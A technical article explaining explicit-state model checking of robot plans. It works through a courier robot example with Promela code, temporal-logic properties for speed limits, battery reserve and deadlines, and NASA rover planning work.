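# Explicit-State Model Checking of Robot Plans for Overspeed, Battery Exhaustion and Missed Goals

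## What it means to check a robot plan exhaustively

In explicit-state model checking, a computer program works out every situation that a design can lead to, one by one, and checks each against a stated requirement. Engineers first used it on communication protocols and computer hardware, where rare coincidences of timing cause faults that are hard to reproduce. From the late 1990s, researchers at NASA tried it on the software and planning systems of spacecraft and robots. For a vehicle, the requirements can be as simple as staying under the speed limit, keeping some charge in the battery and reaching its goal.

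### Plans and test runs

A plan is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, that a vehicle carries out to reach a goal. A courier robot in an office might have the plan "take the parcel, drive down the corridor, hand the parcel over", with a branch for a blocked corridor. People write some plans by hand, and others come from a planner, a program that computes a plan from a starting situation, a goal and a planning model. The planning model describes the allowed actions, their conditions and their effects. One model can yield many plans, most of which nobody sees before the vehicle needs them. Havelund, Groce and colleagues explain in *Automated Testing of Planning Models* that Aspen, a planner NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built for spacecraft, uses rules of thumb to search for a single good plan. This makes Aspen quick, but it also means that ten good plans are only weak evidence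 that the next one will be good.

Developers usually gain confidence in such software by running it in chosen scenarios and comparing the output with the expected result. Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, explained why this kind of testing works badly for autonomous systems. Their control loops close on board, so testers have trouble attaching their equipment and steering the software through a chosen scenario. The software must also respond to any combination of events, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the system. Where several parts of the software run at once, the same inputs can lead to different behaviour from one run to the next, so software that passes a test may later fail the same test. A timing fault of this sort halted the software controlling the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, after a year of testing.

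Suppose the courier's corridor has 20 sections, and each section uses one unit of charge if the floor is clear and two if the wheels slip. The plan then has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible runs. If the robot sets out with 40 units, the battery ends up empty only in the run where the wheels slip on every section. A thousand test runs would leave more than 99.9 per cent of the possible runs untried. Even if the wheels were as likely to slip as not on every section, a thousand random tests would have only about one chance in a thousand of including the run that empties the battery.

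If wheel slips are independent, the one run in a million perhaps hardly matters. But a wet floor makes the wheels slip on every section, and that run then becomes the expected one. In their survey of the field, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) hold that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly.

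### States, transitions and invariants

To cover every run, one needs a description of the vehicle and its surroundings with only finitely many situations in it. Such a description is a finite-state system, and it has three parts:

- a finite set *S* of states, where a state is one value for every variable of the model;
- a set *I* of start states, drawn from *S*;
- a transition relation *R*, a set of pairs of states, which contains the pair (*s*, *s′*) whenever the system may move from *s* to *s′* in one step.

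In a version of the courier example with a three-section corridor, two variables describe the robot, its position *p* (0 to 3) and its charge *c* (0 to 6), which gives 4 × 7 = 28 states. The robot starts at the near end with six units in the battery, so the only start state is (0, 6). Each move takes it one section forward and uses one or two units, so (*p*, *c*) has transitions to (*p* + 1, *c* − 1) and (*p* + 1, *c* − 2), provided the battery holds that much. The robot stops at position 3. Whether the wheels slip is an environment choice, meaning that the model allows several outcomes the robot does not control, and a checker follows all of them.

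A reachable state is one that some run of the model arrives at from its start. More exactly, the reachable states are the smallest set that contains every start state and, along with any state in it, every state one transition further on. For the courier they are these:

| Position | Charge on arrival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 or 4 |
| 2 | 4, 3 or 2 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 or 0 |

That makes ten states out of 28. The other eighteen can be written down but never happen.

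An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. Let the courier's be "the charge is at least 1", where 1 is the reserve, the lowest charge that the plan is allowed to reach. The state (0, 0), a robot with a flat battery that has not yet moved, breaks this condition, and it does not matter, because no run arrives there. The state (3, 0) breaks it too, and one run does arrive there:

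(0, 6) → (1, 4) → (2, 2) → (3, 0)

This run is a counterexample, a sequence of permitted moves from a start state to a violation. From it the engineer learns that the plan fails and also how it fails, which is often more useful. Edmund Clarke, one of the founders of model checking, wrote in his chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008) that some people use the technique just for its counterexamples. Here the engineer can easily see the remedy from the run, which is to start the robot with seven units. Every charge in the table then rises by one, the lowest becomes 1, and the invariant holds on all eight runs.

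A checker saves work by exploring states instead of runs. The courier can arrive at position 2 with three units left in two ways, by slipping on the first section or on the second. In this model, what can happen next depends only on the state, so the checker does not need to explore the rest of the corridor twice. It stores the states it has visited and does not explore them again. In the corridor of 20 sections, the 1,048,576 runs pass through only 231 reachable states, so the checker needs to examine at most 231 states.

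### How other methods differ

Simulation uses the same kind of model but follows one run at a time, with a person or a random number generator making each environment choice. It has the same weakness as testing, but it is a good way to discover that a model is nonsense before starting a full search that may take hours. Holzmann (1997), in *The Model Checker SPIN*, described simulating a design until it seems to behave as intended, then searching exhaustively, then feeding any counterexample back into the simulator to find its cause. SPIN, Holzmann's program, is one of the best-known explicit-state checkers.

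Symbolic model checking is also exhaustive, but it handles whole sets of states at once, representing them as logical formulas or as decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that encode such formulas. One formula describes the courier's ten reachable states: 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 3 and 6 − 2*p* ≤ *c* ≤ 6 − *p*. *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan, 2000) contrasts SPIN, which generates and explores each state individually, with the symbolic checker SMV. Pecheur reported that SMV took less than a minute to handle a model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars, which had some 10⁵⁰ states. On a small planning model for a robot, SMV took 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and a similar tool, Murphi, needed about 30 seconds.

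People still list states one by one, partly because the diagrams sometimes grow so large that they cancel the benefit of using them. The type of model also matters. Pecheur attributed SMV's speed partly to planning models constraining what happens next so loosely that a great many states are reachable at any time. A single fixed plan is much more constrained and usually leaves only the environment choices open, so the explicit method should lose much less speed relative to SMV.

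In bounded model checking, the user fixes a number of steps *k*, and the tool looks for a violation within *k* steps, usually by encoding the question as one large logical formula for a solver. With a bound of two, the tool finds no violation for the courier that starts with six units, because the courier still has at least two left. With a bound of three, it finds the violation. The search fully covers a plan that always ends within *k* steps, but it can miss later violations by a robot that patrols indefinitely.

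Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each outcome and computes how likely a violation is. For example, if the wheels slip independently on one section in ten, the courier's battery runs flat on one trip in a thousand. An ordinary explicit-state check fails the plan if the bad state is reachable at all, whether the chance is one in two or one in a billion. This is strict, but the engineer doesn't have to supply probabilities, which may not be known. The two approaches can also be used in sequence. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues first used SPIN to check a basic control system for an unmanned aircraft against some of the British Rules of the Air, then added probabilities to their model.

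### From protocols to plans

Automatic searches of this kind began in the 1970s with communication protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages. Gregor Bochmann proposed verifying protocols by exploring all the joint states of the communicating parties, and Colin West independently built tools that did much the same. Gerard Holzmann's first verifier, Pan, built at Bell Labs, found its first bug on 21 November 1980 in a protocol that controlled a data switch. Holzmann wrote its descendant, SPIN, in 1989 and first released it in January 1991. SPIN's input language, Promela, gives every variable and message queue a finite range, so the set of states is always finite, though it can be large.

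In 1981 Clarke and Allen Emerson combined state exploration with temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how events unfold over time. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis arrived at a similar method in France. Clarke explains that the "model" in "model checking" was meant in the logician's sense. The method checks whether a structure of states and transitions is a model of a formula, meaning that the formula is true in it. Clarke says many people mistakenly believe the term originally referred to a simplified picture of a real system. Engineers do use "the model" for the finite-state description itself, though, and this usage is hard to avoid when the real system is a robot.

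Two more explicit-state tools followed, Murphi and TLC. David Dill and his students at Stanford designed Murphi in 1990 and 1991, and hardware engineers used it to check cache-coherence protocols, which keep several processors' copies of the same data in agreement. TLC came at the end of the decade, for checking systems described in TLA+, a mathematical language whose descriptions often set no limit on the number of processors or messages. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) presented TLC as a way to check the invariants of a finite-state model of such a description. Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, recalls in a note on the paper that he had warned Yuan Yu that writing the program would be impossible.

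Planning is similar to the protocol problem. An activity such as "drill" or "transmit" has a condition for starting and an effect on shared resources, much like a process in a concurrent program. Finding a plan means finding an order of execution that leads from the initial state to the goal without getting stuck. NASA researchers had used this similarity by the end of the 1990s. They translated by hand the small robot model mentioned above into the languages of SMV, SPIN and Murphi, and found several flaws that testing had not revealed.

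By 2005, planners had commanded two spacecraft, Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1, and their developers typically tested them only by trying them out. The worry was that a planner might produce a plan unlike any seen before, and that this plan would harm the spacecraft or the mission. In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) expressed the planner's input model in Promela, formally specified the properties of a desirable plan, and used SPIN to check the possible plans against those properties.

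Havelund and colleagues, including Smith and Holzmann, then automated the translation. They compared the usual practice, in which people inspect about a hundred plans by hand, with a search that can analyse billions, although even that search was incomplete on the Earth Observing-1 model. Their teaching example is a planetary rover that drills a hole, transmits the results and recharges. They used SPIN to check the claim that no run ends in a transmission, so any counterexample would be a plan. SPIN produced one in which the rover transmitted before it had drilled anything, because the planning model did not require the buffer to contain data.

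After that was repaired, no plan existed. The rover started with 75 units of power and could recharge by 25, but drilling took 70 and transmitting took 30. This would leave the battery empty, and the model required a charge of at least 10. The team raised the starting charge to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110, which made an acceptable plan possible.

### The model and the vehicle

Both of the rover's faults were in the planning model, so no planner could have made up for them. This seems to be typical. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) reported in the preface to their *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that most errors in planning systems are in these models, which can be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate.

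The checker also works from a model, so its result holds for the vehicle only as far as the model matches the vehicle. Pecheur points out that when a checker reports a violation, an engineer can follow the counterexample to find out whether the design or the model is at fault, but when it reports none, a doubt remains. For that reason, some people describe model checking as a way to prove systems wrong, not right. Building a faithful model can also take longer than checking it. In one NASA project, the modelling took about a month and a half of work and the checking less than a week. The surroundings are even harder to model than the software. Simmons and colleagues left the interaction between the two out of their work because, as of 2000, nobody understood well how to model the environment.

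The courier that starts with seven units passes its check because its charge is at least 1 in every reachable state. In the model, crossing a section uses one or two units. If a worn wheel bearing raises that to three on one section, and the wheels slip on the other two sections, using two units each, the robot reaches the end of the corridor with 7 − 3 − 2 − 2 = 0 units. The checker's result is still correct for the model, which does not include that run.

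## Turning a plan into a finite-state model

The three-section corridor example includes a battery but no speed limit or deadline. A fuller example needs both, so suppose the courier now works outdoors on a short path between two buildings, with wind instead of wheel slip.

### The courier robot

The path has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The robot starts in cell 0 and must reach cell 4 within four steps of equal duration. Speed is the number of cells covered in a step, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Pedestrians use cells 2 and 3, so the speed limit there is 1. A step at speed 1 uses two units of charge and a step at speed 2 uses five, and a headwind may add one unit to either. The battery starts full at ten units, and the reserve is one unit. Cell 2 has a charging point, where the robot gains four units by standing still for a step.

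There are three candidate plans:

| Plan | Speed in each step | Cell at the start and after each step |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 (charging), 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |

Plan A is the fastest, and plan C is plan B with a stop at the charging point. None of the three meets every requirement.

### Choosing the variables

Most of the variables follow from the requirements. Stating a speed limit requires position and speed, stating a battery reserve requires charge, and stating a deadline requires a step count, so a state of the courier consists of these four numbers. The state must also contain whatever determines what can happen next. In plan C this is the step count rather than position alone, because the robot is in cell 2 twice, first about to charge and then about to drive on.

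Other details can be left out. In the rover model that Havelund and colleagues translated for SPIN, every hole had a name and a depth. Their program dropped the name because the planning didn't depend on it, but kept the depth because drilling used ten units of power per unit of depth. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a mail delivery robot much like the courier, with position and charge as its two variables. The robot starts with 20 units of charge, uses one per move and recharges in steps of four. Those variables are enough to check whether it runs out of power away from its charging station, but not whether it speeds.

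Leaving too much out of a model leads to wrong answers. *Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024) compares two models of a robot's skill for driving to a given place. The detailed model has variables for the remaining distance and the battery level. Each metre uses two units of battery, and the skill fails once the level drops below two. The simpler model has neither variable, so its robot can drive forever. A check of the property "the skill cannot execute infinitely often" therefore fails because of the model, not the robot. One remedy is to keep the simpler model and add to the property the expectation that the battery becomes critical after some finite time. This saves states, but the engineer then assumes the discharge instead of checking it.

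### Giving each variable a range

Position runs from 0 to 4 and speed from 0 to 2. The other two ranges must include values that the robot should never reach. The step count runs from 0 to 5 because, if it stopped at 4, the model could not represent a robot that arrives late, after five steps.

Charge ranges from 10 down to −2. In a headwind, the robot uses at most three units per cell at either speed, so it uses at most twelve over the four cells. A negative charge means that the plan needs that much more energy than the robot has. These ranges give 6 × 5 × 3 × 13 = 1,170 combinations of values, most of which never occur.

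Promela, SPIN's input language, has no type that runs from −2 to 10, and the wrong type can hide a flat battery. According to Holzmann's *An Overview of PROMELA*, a `byte` variable holds values from 0 to 255, and SPIN truncates anything outside that range, so 300 becomes 44. By the same rule, −1 becomes 255, so a courier that was one unit short would seem to have 255 units in a battery that holds ten. SPIN warns about truncation during simulation but not during verification, because the warnings would flood the output. The type `short`, which allows negative numbers, avoids the problem.

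Some engineers represent failures as values of a state variable. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) does this with the location variable of a robot that inspects a site with radiation. The values 0 to 3 are waypoints, 4 means success, 5 means that the robot has entered a forbidden zone, and 6 means that it has given up because of a low battery or that an emergency retrieval is complete. Charge runs from 0 to 100, and radiation is either safe, warning or critical. Such codes make failures easy to find, but they can merge outcomes that an engineer would like to distinguish. For example, an engineer cannot tell from location 6 alone whether the battery or the radiation ended the mission.

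### Writing the actions

An action consists of a guard, the condition that must hold before the robot can take it, and an update, which changes the variables. For "drive at speed 1", the guard is that the robot has not yet reached cell 4. The update adds one to the position, subtracts two or three units of charge, records the speed and adds one to the step count. Here is the whole courier in Promela, carrying out plan A:

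```
short step = 0;       /* steps completed */
short pos = 0;        /* current cell */
short speed = 0;      /* speed in the last step */
short charge = 10;    /* may fall below zero */

inline drive(v, cost) {
  atomic {
    pos + v <= 4 ->                   /* guard */
    if
    :: charge = charge - cost         /* calm */
    :: charge = charge - cost - 1     /* headwind */
    fi;
    pos = pos + v;
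    speed = v;
    step++
  }
}

inline recharge() {
  atomic {
    pos == 2 ->                       /* guard */
    if
    :: charge > 6 -> charge = 10      /* battery full */
    :: else -> charge = charge + 4
    fi;
    speed = 0;
    step++
  }
}

active proctype courier() {
  drive(1, 2); drive(2, 5); drive(1, 2)     /* plan A */
}
```

An arrow separates a guard from what follows it, a double colon introduces an option, and `atomic` groups several lines into one uninterrupted step. For plan B, the second-to-last line becomes four copies of `drive(1, 2)`. For plan C, `recharge()` goes between the second and third copies.

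The two guards rule out only what the robot physically cannot do, such as driving past the end of the path or charging where there is no charging point. Neither checks the speed limit or the charge. If the guard of `drive` included the speed limit, plan A would stop in cell 1, and a search for a state in which the robot is too fast would find nothing because the model would have no such state.

Havelund and colleagues put the battery into the guards of their rover model, where drilling can start only if at least ten units of power will remain afterwards. This works for finding plans, which was their aim, because every plan that SPIN finds keeps the reserve. But when an engineer already has a plan and wants to check whether it keeps the reserve, the same guard makes the robot stand still if there is too little power. A program in Edsger Dijkstra's original notation for guarded commands aborts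 when none of its guards holds, whereas a Promela process waits. The Spin manual (1997) notes that temporary blocking is not an error, because processes use it to synchronise. The engineer would therefore see a stationary robot and have to work out that the battery was the cause.

Leaving the charge out of the guard also has a drawback, because a robot with −1 units keeps driving in the model, which a real robot could not do. The search still finds flat batteries, since the run has already passed through a state that exposes the fault. But the run may go on to reach cell 4, so reaching that cell is not enough to count as success.

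The variable `speed` holds the speed of the step the robot has just finished. In plan A, the robot arrives in cell 3 at speed 2, so the checker can find the overspeed in that state. A step at speed 2 from cell 2 to cell 4 would also cross cell 3, but the checker would miss the overspeed because the state after the step has position 4 and speed 2, and cell 4 has no limit. None of the three plans includes such a step. For a model that allows it, the engineer could add a true-or-false variable that the update sets to true whenever a fast step touches cell 2 or 3.

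### Adding the wind and fixing the start

The headwind is an environment choice. In the code, the lines for calm and headwind have no condition, so either can be taken at every step. During verification, SPIN follows every such option, as its manual explains. Plan A therefore has 2³ = 8 runs, and plans B and C have 2⁴ = 16 each, since the wind does not matter while the robot stands still.

Choosing the wind again at every step covers steady wind, gusts and wind that picks up halfway. An engineer could instead choose the wind once at the start and keep it, which would need one more variable and leave two runs per plan. That model would be smaller but would omit every run in which the weather changes. Neither version covers a storm that uses two extra units per step. Holzmann recommends building worst-case assumptions about the environment into a model, and someone who knows the path has to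 decide what the worst case is.

Finally, the model needs a start state. The courier has just one, with step 0, cell 0, speed 0 and ten units of charge. Promela variables start at zero unless given another value, so if the engineer forgot to set the charge, the robot would start with an empty battery. That mistake is easy to notice. It is worse to start the model with a full battery when the real one is usually at nine units, because the plan may pass the check and hide the error. If the gauge is accurate only to one unit, the model can have two start states, one with ten units and one with nine, and the checker then explores both.

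### Checking a plan, a planning model or a policy

In the model of plan A, the robot never has a choice. Only the wind branches, and the check answers a narrow question: does this plan stay within its limits whatever the wind does? To check the planning model instead, the engineer lets the robot choose any action whose guard holds:

```
active proctype courier() {
  do
  :: pos < 4 && step < 5 ->
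       if
       :: drive(1, 2)
       :: drive(2, 5)
       :: recharge()
       fi
  :: else -> break
  od
}
```

This model permits 13 plans that reach cell 4 within five steps, including A, B and C. It also permits four action sequences that use up the five steps without reaching cell 4, because the robot lingers at the charging point. No sensible planner would propose these four, but they make the claim "every run reaches cell 4" false. Havelund and colleagues warn about such runs. They are a normal part of a planning model, so a claim about all its runs has to be restricted to those that achieve something meaningful.

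If every complete plan in a planning model is safe, the planner cannot produce an unsafe one, however it searches. This result is harder to obtain than a pass for plan B alone, but it is much stronger, and engineers can obtain it before a mission, when nobody yet knows which plans the vehicle will need. Havelund and colleagues note that a tightly constrained model has fewer plans, so engineers can test it more completely, but a vehicle that uses it is less able to respond to unexpected events.

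As with the rover, an engineer can also use a planning model to find a plan by claiming that none exists. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) explain in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* that the claim has to be negative because they use linear temporal logic, in which a formula applies to all runs and there is no way to write "for some run".

This trick needs caution when the model includes environment choices. Suppose the engineer claims that no run reaches cell 4 within four steps with at least one unit left and without speeding. SPIN could refute the claim with plan B in calm air, which ends with two units. But the counterexample includes the wind conditions as well as the robot's actions, so it proves only that the plan works in those conditions. To check whether the plan works in all the wind conditions the model allows, the engineer has to extract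 the robot's actions from the counterexample and check them again as a fixed plan.

A policy gives an action for every state. For example, the courier could always drive at speed 1, except that it charges when it is in cell 2 with fewer than five units. It first reaches cell 2 with six, five or four units, depending on how often it has met a headwind, so it charges then only if it met one on both steps. In the Promela model, the engineer replaces the free choice between actions with this rule, so the wind is once again the only source of branching. A fixed plan is a policy whose action depends only on the step count.

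*Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* (2024) uses a program to compute a policy, also called a controller, from a planning model of a team of cleaning robots. The model represents each robot's position and charge as whole numbers with upper and lower bounds. A robot can move only to a neighbouring room or stay where it is. Its charge rises at a charging station and falls elsewhere, and visiting a room resets a variable that marks the room as dirty. A separate part of the model tracks time and blocks further moves once the robots have reached an error or the end.

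### A published model of overtaking

The courier's speeds are easy to encode because the robot is alone on its path. *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Realtime Overtaking Planning* (Pagojus, Miller and colleagues, 2021) presents a Promela model for a car that has to overtake other vehicles on a straight, busy rural road. The car was simulated in 3D with the game engine Unity. It passed its sensor readings to SPIN, which searched for a safe path, and the car followed that path.

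The model divides the road into segments of 21 metres, the distance a vehicle covers in three seconds at 25.2 kilometres per hour. The team's own car always stays at position 10, and the model stores the other vehicles' positions relative to it. This saves a variable and loses nothing on a straight road, where only the gaps between vehicles matter. The car can accelerate, brake or change lane, and the model represents acceleration by shifting the other vehicles' positions. Three variables, `left_lane`, `crashed` and `overtake_complete`, record the car's lane, whether it has crashed and whether it has finished overtaking. To obtain a plan, the team gave SPIN the claim that the desired outcome never occurs.

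Unlike the courier's headwind, the other vehicles' speeds are constant. The model contains no run in which an oncoming driver speeds up, so the path that SPIN returns is safe only if the other drivers continue as before. Planning again from fresh sensor readings reduces this risk but requires a new model with a new start state each time. In this system, verification took only about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages between the two programs took about three seconds. In that time, a car at 90 kilometres per hour travels 75 metres, more than three segments.

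Two years later, Chandler and Miller, who had both worked on that paper, were dissatisfied with the segments as well as the delay. In *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023), they and their colleagues judged that 21 metres was good enough for rural roads and empty motorways but not for congested streets. Several cars in a traffic jam fit into one segment of that length. Shorter segments would describe surroundings and speeds more accurately, but the number of states would grow until the search was too slow for a moving car.

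They replaced the fixed grid with a model of just 15 states for a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. Each state stands for a place where the robot might be after a few manoeuvres, which can be driving straight on or turning 90 degrees to the left or right. The coordinates of the places to its sides change to fit the nearest obstacle in the current scan, so the model adapts to small differences in the surroundings without gaining states. The team also wrote its own small checker into the robot's program, so that nothing had to be compiled before each plan. In the two trials they described in 2023, updating the model and finding a path together took less than 11 milliseconds.

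The new model has no speeds, and the 2025 version explicitly leaves out how long each manoeuvre takes. This was acceptable because the team assumed that the obstacles stand still. On a road with oncoming traffic, a model without durations would represent a five-second overtaking manoeuvre and a fifteen-second one identically.

### Keeping the order of events and dropping their durations

Plans for real vehicles usually contain times. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of time-action pairs and a makespan, the duration of the whole plan. It checks whether the plan is executable on a hybrid automaton, a model in which some quantities change continuously and others jump. For a planetary rover, equations describe how the battery drains and the position changes between actions. In this notation, with steps as the unit of time, plan C is (0, drive),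 (1, drive), (2, charge), (3, drive), (4, drive) with a makespan of 5.

Many finite-state models record the order of events but not the time between them. Simmons and colleagues translated robot task descriptions for the symbolic checker SMV, keeping conditions such as "task A comes before task B" and leaving out those such as "task C begins in 10 seconds". A task may take any length of time as long as it eventually finishes. Havelund and colleagues turned each rover activity into a process with a beginning and an end, so that drilling and charging can overlap, but the model leaves out the time between an activity's beginning and end. SPIN finally found a plan to drill, then charge, then transmit, and it would have found the same plan whether charging took ten minutes or ten hours.

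If the courier's model lost its step count in this way, the robot would pass through the same cells in the same order under plans B and C. Nothing in the model would show that plan C takes longer, and the engineer could not express the deadline. The model also could not represent speed, which is distance divided by time. An action could still be named "speed 2", but nothing would connect that name to how fast the robot moves. The model could still track the charge used by the courier's actions, since each uses a roughly fixed amount, but it could not include a heater that draws power for as long as the trip lasts.

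A model without durations also contains runs that cannot happen. Suppose a door stays open for 20 seconds and the robot needs eight seconds to pass through it. Because the model records only the order of events, it includes a run in which the door closes on the robot, and the checker reports a collision. This alarm is false, but the checker would report the same collision, correctly, for a robot that needed 25 seconds.

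Leaving out durations adds runs to the model but removes none, so a pass still holds when the requirement concerns only the order of events. The designers of the Earth Observing-1 model worried that one activity might read from the spacecraft's data recorder while another was writing to it. If no order of events lets this happen, no set of durations does either, so Havelund and colleagues could look for the fault without modelling time. When the checker is used to search for a plan, however, the run it returns may be one that the real durations make impossible, so somebody has to put the durations back and check that the plan still works.

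A model can keep durations by adding a clock to the state and advancing it in equal ticks. Simmons and colleagues thought this straightforward in principle, but warned that it typically causes state-space explosion. The courier's step count is such a clock, but its six values are too few to cause this problem. A clock that counts the seconds of a one-hour trip has 3,600 values, and the checker may have to store each combination of position, speed and charge once for every second at which it can occur.

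## Stating overspeed, battery exhaustion and missed goals as checkable properties

The courier's model includes states in which the robot is moving too fast, short of charge or late. The model doesn't mark these states as failures, so the engineer has to define the failures separately, as properties precise enough for a program to test.

### The three properties in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and the courier needs only two of them. G *p*, or "always *p*", is true of a run if the condition *p* holds in every state of the run. F *p*, or "eventually *p*", is true if *p* holds in at least one state. The three requirements then look like this:

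| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| In cells 2 and 3, the speed is always at most 1 | G((*pos* = 2 ∨ *pos* = 3) → *speed* ≤ 1) |
| The charge is always at least 1 | G(*charge* ≥ 1) |
| At step 4, the robot is always in cell 4 | G(*step* = 4 → *pos* = 4) |

The sign ∨ means "or", and the arrow means "if … then". An if-then condition is false only in a state where the left side is true and the right side is false. In cell 1, for example, the speed condition holds at any speed.

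SPIN uses `[]` for G and `<>` for F, so the engineer adds these lines to the Promela model:

```
ltl slow   { [] ((pos == 2 || pos == 3) -> (speed <= 1)) }
ltl power  { [] (charge >= 1) }
ltl ontime { [] ((step == 4) -> (pos == 4)) }
```

Each formula applies G to a condition on a single state, so all three are invariants. The checker can test them one reachable state at a time. For instance, Plan C violates the deadline formula because the robot is still in cell 3 at step 4.

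Engineers who would rather not write formulas can use a restricted form of English. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe using FRET, a NASA tool that translates such sentences into temporal logic. For one example, a rover that visits unexpectedly hot places on a grid map, they drew up 28 requirements from an analysis of what could go wrong, including "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". This requirement needs the word "always" because FRET defaults to "eventually" when the engineer leaves the timing out. "Courier shall satisfy pos = 4" would become F(*pos* = 4), which has no deadline.

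The mail delivery robot mentioned earlier comes from a project with a similar approach. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) have engineers fill in sentence templates, and a program then generates properties from them for several verification tools (*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*). This makes the properties easier to write, but somebody still has to decide which ones the robot needs. Farrell and colleagues consider that decision one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods.

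### "Eventually" and deadlines

F(*pos* = 4) looks like a simpler way to state the courier's goal, but it is a different kind of property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs, namely those that satisfy it:

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
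- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole run in *P*.

The battery requirement is a safety property because once the charge reaches zero, nothing later in the run can undo the failure. "Eventually reaches cell 4" is a liveness property because after any number of steps the robot might still arrive. The definition allows any continuation, including ones that the model does not permit, so a robot with a flat battery in cell 3 has not yet violated the liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot stays under the limit until it reaches cell 4" combines the safety property that the robot does not speed before arriving with the liveness property that it eventually arrives.

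No finite run can violate a liveness property, so a counterexample must be infinite. In a finite model, such a run must revisit a state. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) describes the result as lasso-shaped, with a first stretch that leads into a loop. Suppose the engineer removes the step count from the courier's planning model. The robot can then drive to cell 2, charge its battery fully and keep charging. The state with position 2, speed 0 and charge 10 leads back to itself, so this run violates F(*pos* = 4). To find such counterexamples, the checker has to look for cycles as well as bad states. A run that stops also counts as a loop, because by convention its last state repeats forever.

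Some of these loops are unrealistic. Suppose a pedestrian may block the path at any step, and the courier waits until the path is clear. F(*pos* = 4) fails because in one run the pedestrian never moves. To exclude that run, the engineer can add a fairness assumption, which requires something to happen again and again. The property becomes G F *clear* → F(*pos* = 4), where G F *clear* means that, however long the courier has waited, the path will later be clear. In an example from Biere and colleagues, two tasks each count to 7 but only one can advance at a time, so both finish only if each keeps getting a turn. A fairness assumption may be false in practice, for example if the path is blocked by a parked van.

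Even when the property holds, the courier may arrive arbitrarily late, because "eventually" sets no time limit. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some limit", and that a liveness result is often unacceptable without a bound on the wait. They therefore added an operator for "promptly" to temporal logic.

The courier has a known deadline, so its goal can be stated without the new operator. If the robot is not in cell 4 at step 4, the run has failed at that step, and checking this requires no loop or fairness assumption. Biere and colleagues' general method is to add a step counter and a true-or-false variable that records whether the goal has been reached, then test the variable at the deadline. The courier doesn't need the variable because it stays in cell 4 once it gets there, but a patrol robot that passes its goal and drives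 on would.

There is a catch, which Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, made precise. A requirement that something happen within a time limit behaves much like a safety property, but only on the condition that time progresses. The courier's time is its step count, and in plan A this stops at 3. The deadline formula concerns only states with step 4, so plan A passes without any test of its position. The verdict happens to be right, since plan A reaches cell 4 early. But a plan that drove three cells and stopped in cell 3 would pass as well. The remedy is to let the robot wait after its last action until the deadline has come:

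```
do
:: atomic { step < 4 -> speed = 0; step++ }
:: else -> break
od
```

With these lines at the end of the `courier` process, the plan that stops in cell 3 fails, as it should.

### Guards and invariants

A guard and an invariant can contain the same condition, such as "the charge is at least 1", but the guard determines which transitions exist in the model, while the invariant is a claim about the states those transitions lead to. If every action has a guard that keeps the charge at 1 or more, and the robot starts with at least that much, the invariant cannot fail, even for a courier that starts with a single unit and never leaves cell 0.

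Plan B has no battery guard. The robot reaches cell 4 with two battery units left in calm air, and one fewer for each step with a headwind. It therefore violates the reserve requirement in the 11 of 16 runs with at least two headwinds, and SPIN prints one of these runs.

Suppose the engineer adds a guard that allows a step only if at least one unit would remain even in a headwind. A step at speed 1 then requires a charge of four. The robot reaches cell 3 with four units if the first three steps were calm, and otherwise with three, two or one. In seven of the eight wind patterns, it therefore never leaves cell 3. All three formulas still pass, because the robot never speeds, its charge never drops below 1, and it never reaches step 4, since it is stuck before the waiting lines.

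Checking the property F(*pos* = 4) would reveal the problem, since a robot stuck in cell 3 never reaches cell 4. SPIN's routine search for processes that stop before their last line would also reveal it, but SPIN switches this search off while it checks a temporal formula, so an engineer who uses guards for the battery should run the search separately.

A model should include such a guard if the real vehicle refuses to start an activity below a set charge. In slides about the planner aboard NASA's Perseverance rover, JPL lists minimum and maximum battery levels among the constraints that operators provide. With the guard in the model, the engineer needs to find out where the vehicle might halt, which a check of the reserve cannot show.

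### NASA's drilling rover

Havelund and colleagues used a drilling rover as their teaching example and wrote its battery limits into the guards. Checking that "the power is always at least 10" would therefore have been pointless, so they used SPIN to look for plans instead.

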